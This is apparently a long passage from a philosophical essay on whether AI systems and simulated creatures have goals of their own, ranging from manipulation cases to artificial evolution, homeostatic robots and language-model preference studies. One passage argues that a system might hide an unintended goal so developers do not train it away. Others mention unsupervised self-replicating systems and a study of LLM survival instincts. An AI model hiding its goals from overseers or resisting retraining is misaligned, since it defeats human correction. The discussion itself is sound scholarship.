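De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, examine a rival proposal that victims of manipulation aren't responsible because they are subject to someone else's will. But an electrical storm could change a woman just as the psychologists changed Sally. If she isn't responsible either, the presence of a manipulator can't be the whole explanation. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that Ernie's parents conceive him intending that he do something specific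 thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intention has no bearing on whether the adult Ernie is responsible.

Kadri Vihvelin asks whether people excuse Ernie because he looks like Diana's tool. If being a tool is a good reason to excuse him, ordinary people differ from him, because they are nobody's tools. If it is a bad reason, the intuition that he should be excused is not evidence. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, also rejects the premise that Ernie is no different from ordinary people, and gives a broader version of this dilemma that doesn't mention tools.

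Philosophers argue about whether Ernie is free, but all sides take for granted that he wants to do what he does and that these desires are his, even though Diana planned them, benefits from them and foresaw every consequence. By the same reasoning, an engineer with Diana's powers wouldn't own a machine's goals just because she had planned them. A critic who thinks the machine is different has to point to something else that it lacks, such as a living body or consciousness, and that lack, rather than the planning, would then decide whose goals they are.

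Pereboom's first case may be an exception. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that when someone intervenes directly in the process that leads to a movement, the movement stops being an exercise of the victim's agency. Ordinary causes don't have this effect. By this reasoning, an operator who redirects a robot by altering its network's activity is steering it in a way that an engineer who wrote its reward function years ago is not, and the robot's resulting movements are at least partly the operator's doing.

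Real engineers also lack Diana's foresight. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why, if Diana gave Ernie free will, she isn't worried that he will use it differently than she planned. He concludes that Ernie isn't free to do otherwise. AI developers do have reason to worry about what their systems will do. The CoinRun program, for example, ran past the coin. But builders worry about bridges too, so a designer's uncertainty isn't good evidence that what she designed is free or has goals.

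### Whether natural evolution is the only acceptable origin

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that processes other than natural evolution can produce goals. Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, describes evolution as a short-sighted search that makes random changes to cells and keeps some of them, under many pressures unrelated to intelligence. He argues that if such a process can produce real minds, careful engineering can too, with a wider choice of materials.

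This is a good argument against the idea that natural selection has a special power to create minds. It is a weaker reply to people who object that designers, unlike evolution, want something. The case of Ernie is a better reply to them, because Diana wants something too.

Levin also appeals to hybrids of living and engineered parts. Researchers have connected living neurons to robots, and have trained a dish of neurons to fly a simulated plane. Bioengineers could in principle build anything from a human brain with a few electronic parts to a robot with a few brain cells. Levin asks how many living cells a robot would need before it really cared about anything, and thinks no answer is convincing. A gradual series doesn't prove that its two ends are alike, just as dusk doesn't make day the same as night. But the series is a problem for anyone who thinks a system's origin gives a yes-or-no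 answer about whether its goals are its own, because many hybrids would be partly evolved and partly designed.

Levin would determine a system's degree of agency by testing which way of influencing it works best. To change what a clock does, someone has to rebuild it. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. This ranking helps to explain why some kinds of control threaten a system's ownership of its goals more than others. A good argument changes a person's mind through her own judgement, whereas the psychologists who implanted Sally's values bypassed her judgement. Developers can influence a language model in both ways, by changing its connections or by giving it reasons in a prompt.

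### Who answers for what a machine does

Many writers hold that humans must answer for whatever a machine does. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that if the point of accountability is to maintain or improve society, only humans should count as moral agents. It warns of "ethics sinks", in which nobody takes responsibility for a harm and nobody notices, because people have wrongly blamed something like software. It adds that designers make a moral choice when they make this misplaced blame more or less likely.

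None of this depends on whose goals the software has. A dog that bites a postman may be acting for itself, but its owner still has to answer for it. By contrast, *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) relies on derived goals. It reports that most philosophers deny that AI systems can be accountable, because outsiders define their goals and so the systems can't explain or justify what they do. The conclusion may be right for present systems, but the reason is weak. The violinist can explain why she cancelled a concert even though her parents gave her the goal of playing well.

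Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that responsibility requires control over one's actions, an aim, and knowledge of the harm that may follow. He thinks machines lack this control because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind their choices, much as a covert manipulator might. Companies are artificial too, but he thinks they can be responsible because they draw on the free choices of their human members. He makes an exception for machines with a "weak design", which is abstract enough to leave them the freedom that responsibility requires.

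That exception could turn out to be large. When a coding model reads an error message, its representation of the fault comes from the message, not from anything its designers decided. The model's basic rewards are a better example of something designers fixed. But Ernie's case shows how hard it is to explain why having its rewards fixed in advance should excuse a machine without also excusing people in a deterministic universe.

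Gudmunsen's thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, treats deference as the problem. Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine that stores snapshots of situations in which people acted, finds the one that best matches its own situation, and does what the person did. The machine responds to moral reasons about as well as an average human, but it resembles a woman who gives up meat only because a trustworthy friend tells her that eating it is wrong. If relying on others like this undermines autonomy, the machine isn't responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen suggests that systems trained on human feedback may defer too, and that every designed system might, since it takes for granted the reasons it was built to follow. This last step goes too far, because everyone starts with some values they didn't choose, and the woman was at fault for not thinking further when she could have.

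Sripada's argument about reinforcement learners doesn't depend on who designed them. A learner whose reward function favours cheese over grapes will choose grapes only by accident or because it wrongly expects them to lead to cheese. Likewise, a learner with a thoroughly selfish reward function can't knowingly and competently do the right thing at its own expense. It can't learn better aims either, because it learns only to do better by the standard its reward function sets. Sripada concludes that such a learner isn't truly responsible for acting badly, and that the same is true of reinforcement learners in general.

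Sripada considers several possible solutions. Randomness would make the learner less predictable but no freer. A higher-order reward function that selected the ordinary one would raise the same problem. Bayesian reasoners can start with strange beliefs and let evidence correct them, but Sripada thinks the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores their accuracy, not to their starting beliefs. He does allow that a learner can form new attachments. A child who enjoys time with his father and displays of athletic skill may come to care about the Detroit Lions, but the tendencies that led him to the team were already there.

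This argument applies whether a designer or biology set the rewards, so a critic of machines can't use it to reserve responsibility for humans. If people are reinforcement learners, which Sripada leaves open, they aren't truly responsible either. He also says the reward function establishes what matters to the agent, so a system could have aims of its own without being responsible for acting on them.

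The argument is also less convincing for good behaviour than for bad. De Marco and Cyr describe a view on which responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. A learner whose rewards led it to help people for their own sake might have this ability and so deserve praise, even though it couldn't knowingly choose to be cruel.

### Whether a machine's interests count

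A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would have moral status in the near future. They described two possible routes to it, consciousness and "robust agency", which involves pursuing goals through states like beliefs, desires and intentions. Whether a machine's goals are its own affects the two routes differently.

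Being designed for someone else's purposes hardly matters if a system can suffer. Pain is bad for a guide dog even though the dog was bred for somebody else's benefit. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin treats sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as arguably sufficient for moral status and perhaps necessary. He considers the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests such experiences require. He replies that animals have good and bad feelings about external events such as reproduction, as well as about maintaining themselves. He adds that a non-living system could have the same internal processes that produce those feelings, and that conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system.

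Enactivists can accept that last premise and say that metabolism is one of the things that have to happen inside the system. But if Butlin is right, a machine's feelings wouldn't belong to its engineers, whatever they had built it to do.

The engineers' reward signal wouldn't necessarily be a pleasure either. In a simple form of training, a network processes an input, and then an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the connections. The reward can't affect how the network processed that input, so Butlin thinks it gives no reason to think the network felt good about it. He finds a better candidate in AlphaGo, a Go program with a network that rates possible future positions. Those ratings influence which move it chooses, even after training. Butlin claims that the ratings play part of the role that good and bad feelings play in animals, not that AlphaGo is conscious.

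Whether a system's goals are its own matters much more on the agency route. If a robot's goal of docking belongs to the Hamburg engineers, then someone who blocks its path frustrates the engineers, not the robot. The robot could have an interest in getting through only if the goal were its own.

Even then, it isn't obvious that the interest would count. People care about things they will never experience, such as whether their novel gets published after they die. This suggests that getting what one wants can matter apart from how it feels. But these people are sentient, so the example doesn't establish that having its goals frustrated matters to something that has never felt anything. Minimal agency would also be far too generous a test. Chai and Railton count a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, and few people think that shutting a door in front of one wrongs it. Long and colleagues avoid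 that result by requiring robust agency, but they still need to explain why more planning and reflection would make a goal matter morally if nothing ever feels good or bad to the system.

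## Whether artificial evolution or self-maintenance would be enough

Some critics say machines have no goals of their own because they did not evolve, and others say it is because they do not keep themselves alive. Engineers can try to add either evolution or self-maintenance. For more than thirty years they have built simulated creatures that breed and die, and they have also begun to build learning systems with something like bodily needs.

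### Creatures that inherit their preferences

In Singh and colleagues' simulations, an outside search picked the best reward function. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman had already let births and deaths in a simulated world determine which reward functions survived, to test whether creatures could learn with natural selection as the only feedback.

Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network chose its moves and changed with experience. The evaluation network rated how good the current situation was. The creature inherited this network from its parents and kept it unchanged for life. After each move, it compared the new rating with the previous one:

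r = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is what the creature senses at step t, and E is the rating. A positive r makes the creature more likely to repeat the move in a similar situation, and a negative r makes it less likely. If a creature rates an empty view at 0.4 and a plant right beside it at 0.7, moving up to the plant gives r = 0.3, so the creature learns to approach plants, its food. A creature with the opposite ratings would learn just as readily to avoid plants, and would probably starve before reproducing.

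The creatures died when they ran out of energy or health and reproduced when they had enough energy; nobody scored them. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one. They ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

The original study reported no statistical tests and left out details needed to repeat it. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt its world as a 100-by-100 grid with plants, predators, walls and trees to hide in. They ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature and measured how long the population lasted, up to 2,000 steps.

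| Kind of creature | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together again did better than either alone, but evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved by itself, and evolution alone did slightly worse than moving at random. Creatures that used short lists of if-then rules instead of neural networks survived even longer, averaging 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, so survival did not depend on brain-like structure.

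Ackley and Littman decided that plants would supply energy to their simulated creatures, but no engineer told the creatures that plants are good. Choosing what is nutritious is different from choosing what a creature likes. If a zookeeper changed the food in an enclosure, the animals might come to like different food over many generations, and the liking would still be theirs. It is more doubtful whether a simulated creature likes anything.

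### Causes inside an evolved brain

Most artificial evolution does use a score. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues evolved "Markov brains", networks of simple on-off elements whose wiring depends on a genome. Each simulated creature had two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between. Blocks fell towards it one at a time, and it had to move left or right to catch blocks of some sizes and dodge others. Its fitness score was the share of 128 blocks it handled correctly. The team did 50 runs per task, each with 100 creatures per generation for 60,000 generations.

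In the easiest task, catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide, 13 of the 50 runs produced perfect players. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares the brains of two of these players. In one brain, signals travel only from sensors to motors, while in the other, two of the middle elements also affect each other. Both play equally well, but Albantakis argues that only the second brain contains a unit that exists in its own right, whether or not an observer defines its boundary.

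The argument relies on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another. One of its measures, cause information, is the amount that a part's current state reveals about the system's previous state:

ci = D(p(zₜ₋₁ | mₜ), p(zₜ₋₁))

Here mₜ is the current state of the part, zₜ₋₁ stands for the possible states of the system one step earlier, p gives their probabilities, and D is the difference between the probabilities with and without knowledge of mₜ. An AND gate, for example, switches on only if both its inputs were on. The calculation first treats all four combinations of inputs as equally likely. Only one combination remains possible if the gate is on, but three do if it is off, so the gate constrains its past more when it is on. A similar formula covers effects on the next step. Φ (phi) is roughly how much of this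 information is lost if one cuts the system at its weakest point. In the brain with only forward connections, Φ is 0 because the rest of the system does not affect at least one part.

Albantakis and colleagues found more integration in creatures that evolved on tasks requiring more memory. In the easy task, integration gave no clear advantage, and only six of the 13 perfect players had feedback connections. Albantakis does not conclude that any of these creatures has goals. The experimenters wrote the rule that selected creatures for catching small blocks, and on this account being selected by such a rule is far from having intrinsic goals.

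Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, in *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), traced the causes of simulated creatures' movements back up to 15 steps. In creatures that evolved with one sensor instead of two, the elements between the sensors and motors accounted for a larger share of the causes, because these creatures had to rely more on memory. The team suggest that an agent might be a system that maintains its own causal borders and performs actions that originate inside it.

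But an action can originate inside a system without serving the system's own goal. An oven with a timer switches itself off because of its internal state, hours after somebody set it. The measures also describe the logic of a program, and Albantakis holds that information plays a causal role only if a physical mechanism carries it. The program ran on an ordinary computer, whose circuits are not laid out like a Markov brain. Someone who built the brain out of physical logic gates would avoid this problem, but would still have chosen which blocks it had to catch.

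### When an experimenter chooses the fitness rule

A common objection to artificial evolution is that designers choose both the parameters of the simulation and the standard for scoring fitness, as Sims points out in *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022).

In *Artificial Id* (2026), Shkolnikov tried to evolve controllers without scoring their behaviour. Each controller is a program with only twenty adjustable numbers that moves a simulated body, loosely modelled on a bacterium, around a dish. It has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. No controller receives a reward or any information about its remaining time. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages side by side for 100 lifetimes. In a world where the body had to sense food locally to stay near it, the share of time near food rose from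 about 3% to between 68% and 86%. After Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors, populations that could still change adapted to the new mapping, while a frozen controller steered away from food.

In an easier world, the lineages evolved a constant backward push that kept the body near the food without using the sensors. Shkolnikov had not intended this, just as CoinRun's designers had not intended agents to run to the wall.

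Shkolnikov accepts that persistence still works as a fitness criterion for the population, and somebody had to decide that food would slow the clock. But a fitness rule determines only which controllers get copied, not how they meet the rule. It therefore gives us no more reason to call their goals derived than selective breeding gives us to call a dog's goals derived. A critic can answer that dogs wanted things before anyone bred them, so breeders only redirected existing desires, whereas a population of random networks starts with none. That is true, but it is a reason to doubt that the networks ever acquire desires, not a reason to think that any desires they did acquire would belong to the experimenter.

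### Programs that copy themselves

Replicators can also appear without any fitness rule. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as to move a pointer, add one or copy a byte. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program and separated the halves. A program could overwrite itself and its partner as it ran.

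Nothing in this set-up rewards copying, yet in 40% of 1,000 runs self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. When a self-copying program S runs in front of another program F, the result is two copies of S:

S + F → 2S

The copies multiply until they compete for space. Self-copying programs don't appear on their own in every programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest one the team managed to write took 60 bytes, and none appeared in billions of executions.

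The team thought that interaction between programs was mainly responsible for creating the first replicators. Two of its members later took part in a study that found otherwise, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which used a test that detects a self-copying program before it spreads. With interacting programs, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. It took about 29 million with completely random programs, but only 94,000 with random programs in which the researchers made useful bytes more common. Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to take over. It contributes more to the spread and competition that selection depends on than to the creation of replicators.

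The objection about chosen fitness rules doesn't apply to these programs. The researchers were looking for replicators, just as Floreano and Mondada wanted to see whether their robot would find its charger, but nobody picked which programs to keep. If a replicator has a goal, no experimenter set it. But one typical replicator is a short loop that copies one byte after another onto whatever lies beside it. It doesn't learn, and it treats a rival program and a string of zeros the same way. Saying that it wants to reproduce adds nothing to a description of the loop, so it lacks derived goals only because it has no goals at all. It also doesn't meet Lee's standard, which requires physical reproduction.

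More elaborate programs could evolve from these beginnings. In Tierra, an earlier system that started from a hand-written replicator, parasites evolved that exploited other programs' code. This still falls far short of learning which actions are beneficial.

### Natural selection or domestication

AI companies also keep some systems and drop others. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. The process meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the systems differ, some do better than others, and successors inherit their features. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept this but think the process is closer to domestication.

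The usual test of whether an animal is domesticated is whether people control its reproduction. House cats meet it only partly, since most choose their own mates. AI companies have similar control over their models, since they decide which to develop, release and withdraw. Their engineers also make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from rivals, whereas natural selection works mostly through small, undirected changes that offspring inherit from parents. A domesticated system is not necessarily safe, because domestication favours whatever the breeders want, and an army might want lethal systems. Boudry and Friederich use "going feral" to describe systems copying themselves and competing without supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

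A system that understood how its developers were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to do this, so the argument may be circular. Their reply works only if the hidden motive has to be selfish. A program with any unintended goal, even a harmless one like reaching the end of an obstacle course, would have a reason to hide that goal if it understood that its developers would otherwise train it away.

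Domestication helps explain why commercial systems tend to behave in ways that suit their makers, but it doesn't settle whose goals the systems have, just as it doesn't for cows.

### Rewards that depend on need

Other researchers have tried to give machines needs. Much of this work uses a theory from Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They assume that an animal's body has a target for each quantity it regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's current state and those targets. In the simplest version this is ordinary geometric distance, which for two quantities is

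D(H) = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²]

where H is the state of the body, h₁ and h₂ are the current levels, and h₁* and h₂* are the targets. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Suppose an animal has a target of 10 units each for energy and water, and now has 7 units of energy and 6 of water. It is 3 units short of energy and 4 short of water, so its drive is 5.

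| What the animal does | Energy | Water | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a meal worth 3 energy | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Drinks 4 units of water | 7 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Eats a salty meal worth 3 energy that costs 1 water | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the animal already had 10 of each, the first meal would take it 3 units past its energy target and bring a reward of −3. The value of food therefore depends on the state of the body, whereas the Hamburg robot got the same reward for docking whether its battery was full or empty.

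Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if future rewards count for less than present ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its targets over time. The result depends on this discounting, because without it the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that went straight from a drive of 5 to 0 would earn 5, and so would one whose drive climbed to 50 before falling to 0, if it survived.

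The theory also allows for action before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a warning signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance.

For enactivists, homeostatic reinforcement learning could supply the direct link between need and behaviour that *E. coli* often lacks. In a homeostatic learner, the need itself produces the reward that shapes behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this approach for autonomous robots.

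### Robots with something to lose

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have to keep their own condition within safe bounds. They asked whether a machine that follows orders until it destroys itself should be called intelligent. Their robots would be made of soft materials full of sensors. Soft materials can stretch and tear by degrees, so a robot could detect damage and respond before it stopped working. Man and Damasio thought the robot's internal signals about its condition might come to play the role that feelings play in animals.

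They tried a small version of the idea in software with Hartmut Neven in 2022. The images that a network classified could raise or lower its learning rate, so it had to recognise them correctly to protect its ability to learn. The network adapted better than an ordinary one when the researchers kept changing which label went with which image.

Yoshida and Man, in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), say that a body is vulnerable if it gets harder to look after as its condition worsens. In their simplest simulation, one creature had food and its partner had none. At each step the first creature could eat or pass food across. It rarely helped when its drive depended only on its own energy, even if it could observe the partner's energy. It did help when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

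D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

In a more elaborate world, a creature with very low energy could no longer move, and its partner had to feed it.

The experimenters produced this concern for the partner by adding a term to an equation, but that alone doesn't make it the experimenters' concern. The example's weakness is that neither creature could actually starve.

### Whether a simulated need is a need

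*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes homeostatic learning as tying an agent's drives to its own bodily states. In a simulation, however, the "body" is a set of numbers, and a programmer could rename the variable "energy" to "applause" without changing what the program does.

Yin and Wu argue in *Generative models of living development* (2026) that a variable is a concern only if it helps keep the system working, influences the system's actions in several areas, leaves the system vulnerable when the variable is disturbed, and can change through the system's own history. Labeling a variable "energy" or "pain" is not enough. They would call a variable that meets these conditions only a functional concern, and they leave open whether the system experiences it.

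Yoshida and Man's creatures partly meet these conditions inside their simulated world. If a creature's energy falls too low, the episode ends. But the program then starts another episode, and the network that controls the creature has lost nothing. The network learns from the failure and can get better at surviving after many such failures, whereas an animal that starves is dead and can't learn from it.

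Sims argues that a system can have a concern for itself only if its parts share a common fate to some degree, it controls its exchange of energy with its surroundings, and its body carries information about its own state as well as the outside world. The simulated creature and its network don't share a common fate. A soft robot's body and software might not either, if the owner can load the software into a new body after the old one tears.

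But making a backup doesn't seem to remove a need. A woman with a perfect copy of herself in storage would still need food. Jaeger makes a better objection, which is that a computer simulating cells keeps running whatever happens to them. This doesn't apply to a robot with a real battery. The Hamburg robot already needed electricity. If the engineers made its reward depend on the battery's actual charge, the robot would have a real need that also guided its behaviour.

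Real needs also limit what engineers can choose. In a simulation, they can set the energy target at any level, but a real robot's battery will run flat if they set the target too low. The robot would still not make its own parts, so it would fail individuality, one of the enactivists' three conditions. But it would be harder to argue that running flat was a failure only by the engineers' standard.

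Pezzulo and Levin, in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), use a much less demanding definition of "goal". They count any preferred state towards which a system steers, so even a simple set point is a small goal. Systems differ in how far their goals reach in space and time: a bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can work towards stable food prices in the next century. On this view, a machine can have a goal without having bodily needs, but a thermostat also has a goal.

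### Living neurons and a copied fly brain

Some systems combine living and artificial parts. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs described DishBrain, a layer of roughly 800,000 living human or mouse neurons that played a version of the video game Pong. Electrodes under the cells signalled where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a short, regular pulse after a hit and several seconds of irregular stimulation after a miss. Rallies grew longer within about five minutes of play. The team proposed that neurons adjust their activity to make their input more predictable. They also called the cells sentient, and other researchers objected in the same journal a year later.

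Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained machine of this kind, the CL1, in 2025. In early 2026 it showed neurons on a CL1 playing the shooting game *Doom*. Trainable software translated between the game and the cells, which makes it harder to tell how much of the learning took place in the neurons.

Every neuron in DishBrain maintains itself, which no robot does. But people supply the nutrients whether or not the paddle hits the ball, so playing well does nothing to keep the cells alive. DishBrain has both self-maintenance and learning, but neither depends on the other. If the team's explanation is right, the cells' activity shifts towards predictable input, and hitting the ball matters only because the experimenters made it the way to get that input. An experimenter could connect learning to self-maintenance by releasing nutrients only after successful rallies, and enactivists would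 then have a better reason to count the whole dish as an agent.

Simulations of a fruit fly's brain copy its wiring but contain no living cells. In 2024 a large consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. They didn't train the network, but when they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated fly body that walked, groomed itself and fed. Separate controllers turned a few of the brain's output signals into leg movements, so the copied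 wiring did not produce the behaviour by itself.

Shiu and colleagues' model does not learn or get hungry. A real fly that hasn't eaten responds more strongly to sugar because its energy level changes how the circuit works. The model copies the feeding circuit but not the fly's need for food. Natural selection shaped the original wiring, but copying that wiring doesn't necessarily give the model the fly's goals, even if evolution gave the fly those goals. Similarly, a recording of a nightingale copies a song that evolved for courtship, but playing it is not an attempt by the recording to attract a mate.

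### How the four positions would classify these systems

| System | Reproduction (Lee) | Self-maintenance (enactivists) | Useful to attribute beliefs and desires (Dennett) | Learning from consequences (Butlin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman's creatures | No: only software gets copied | No: energy is a number | To some degree: they learn to seek what they rate highly | Borderline: they learn from how a move changes their situation, but look only one step ahead |
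| Markov-brain creatures | No: only software gets copied | No | Slightly: "it is trying to catch the small block" predicts its moves | No: they do not learn during their lives |
| Self-copying programs | No: they do not reproduce physically | No: they do not produce the computer that runs them | No: the loop explains everything they do | No |
| Simulated homeostatic learners | No | No: they lose nothing outside the simulation | Yes, in a small way | Yes |
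| Soft robot of the kind Man and Damasio proposed | No, unless it could build copies of itself | Partly: it could suffer real damage, but would not make its own parts | Yes, if it protected itself flexibly | Yes, if it learned from the effects of its actions |
| DishBrain | Probably not: the cells are alive, but the dish does not reproduce | Each cell, yes; the whole dish, no | Slightly | Possibly: it depends on how the cells improve |
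| Fly-brain simulation | No | No | To some degree, once it controls a body | No: the model does not learn |

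## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows about their agency

Companies now run language models as agents that work on a task for hours, recover from their own errors and occasionally do things nobody asked for. People draw opposite conclusions from this. Haidemariam (2026) argues in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* that the newest systems form and revise their own goals. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within pre-programmed objectives. Evidence can help decide between these views only if we can tell from the outside whether a system has a goal.

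### Criteria based on behaviour and causes

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who described AI in 2025 as agency without intelligence, doesn't require an agent to have a mind. On the standard view, as Fourie explains, agency requires beliefs and desires that cause intentional actions. Floridi and Jeff Sanders instead use three increasingly demanding criteria. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other, autonomous if it can also change its own state without an outside trigger, and adaptable if experience can change the rules it follows. A thermostat is interactive. Adding a timer makes it autonomous, and if it also learns when its owners usually come home, it is adaptable.

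A language model with tools and a memory meets all three criteria to some degree. But so does the learning thermostat, which heats the house for its owners, so the criteria are little help in determining whose goals a system pursues.

In 2023 Zachary Kenton and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a causal test for agency. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a mouse runs right to reach some cheese, and an experimenter makes the floor so slippery that stepping right sends the mouse left. If the mouse starts stepping left after it has had a chance to learn this, its choice depends on the effects of its actions. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Their test changes the rules of a situation one at a time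 and records which other rules change in response.

Whether a system passes the test depends on how much of its history the test includes. A robot that is still learning passes. If engineers have frozen its policy, it fails, because it keeps behaving the same way after the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped and walks into the wall. It would pass if the test allowed retraining, but then a thermostat might pass too, since engineers would rewire one that cooled the house when it should heat it. Language models are unusual because they can adapt without retraining. A model with fixed weights can use two swapped commands correctly if the prompt mentions the swap.

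Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on which variables are chosen. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to agency in general. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a reference frame, a set of prior decisions about what counts as a boundary, a goal and so on.

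Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behaviour face a similar problem, because a function that gives zero reward for everything makes every action equally good and therefore fits any behaviour.

The same robot can be an agent in one frame and not in another. Suppose it has a fixed policy of turning left at the window and right at the door. It adapts in a frame where any change in output counts as adapting, because it does different things in different places, but not in a frame where only a change in the rule counts, because the same input always produces the same output. If the two frames are otherwise the same, the robot is an agent only in the first.

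Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. They offer no formal proof yet, and suggest that researchers might choose the frames that best predict or explain behaviour, as Dennett would. Enactivists would reject their view of boundaries. An observer has to decide what to include in Abel and colleagues' examples, a learning program and a person holding a stick, but a cell builds its own membrane.

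### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's stated preferences fit a single ranking. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving some money or saving somebody's life, and presented each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², so as to best predict the answers:

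P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A model without stable preferences might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random answers would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. When asked open questions instead of being offered two options, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

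Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That ratio comes from a fitted curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a modest difference in utility becomes a large difference in lives. The models also had to pick one option, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found later in 2025 that models' answers to questions about values vary a lot with the format of the question. The blogger Arctotherium repeated the comparison with newer models and found that most of them also valued lives unequally, but the valuations differed considerably between models, and one model treated people almost equally.

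A consistent ranking is weak evidence of a goal. A shop's price list ranks every pair of items without cycles, but it has no goals. The 60% result is more relevant because it suggests the ranking predicts answers to a different kind of question. But those answers were only text, and the model lost nothing by giving them.

Imitation could explain much of the consistency. Nearly everyone prefers saving a life to winning a mug, and a larger model learns such regularities better. Imitating a group can still produce inconsistent preferences. If one person ranks three options ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But such cycles are rare when people broadly agree, so a model could avoid most of them by copying common opinion.

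Imitation explains the exchange rates less well, since few people would say that an American life is worth a tenth of a Japanese one. Imitation should also lead models trained on similar text to give similar answers, so the differences between models suggest that later training matters too. Perhaps raters rewarded certain attitudes and the model generalised from them in ways nobody intended. Alternatively, the preferences may belong to the assistant character that developers train a model to play. If a one-line instruction to play a different character reversed the ranking, it would be odd to attribute the preferences to the underlying network.

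### Do they try to survive?

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control simulated creatures on a grid. Each creature could see the five-by-five area around it and send messages in ordinary language across a seven-by-seven area. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reproducing required 150. A creature died when its energy reached zero. The models received a description of their surroundings and the available actions, but no instruction to survive.

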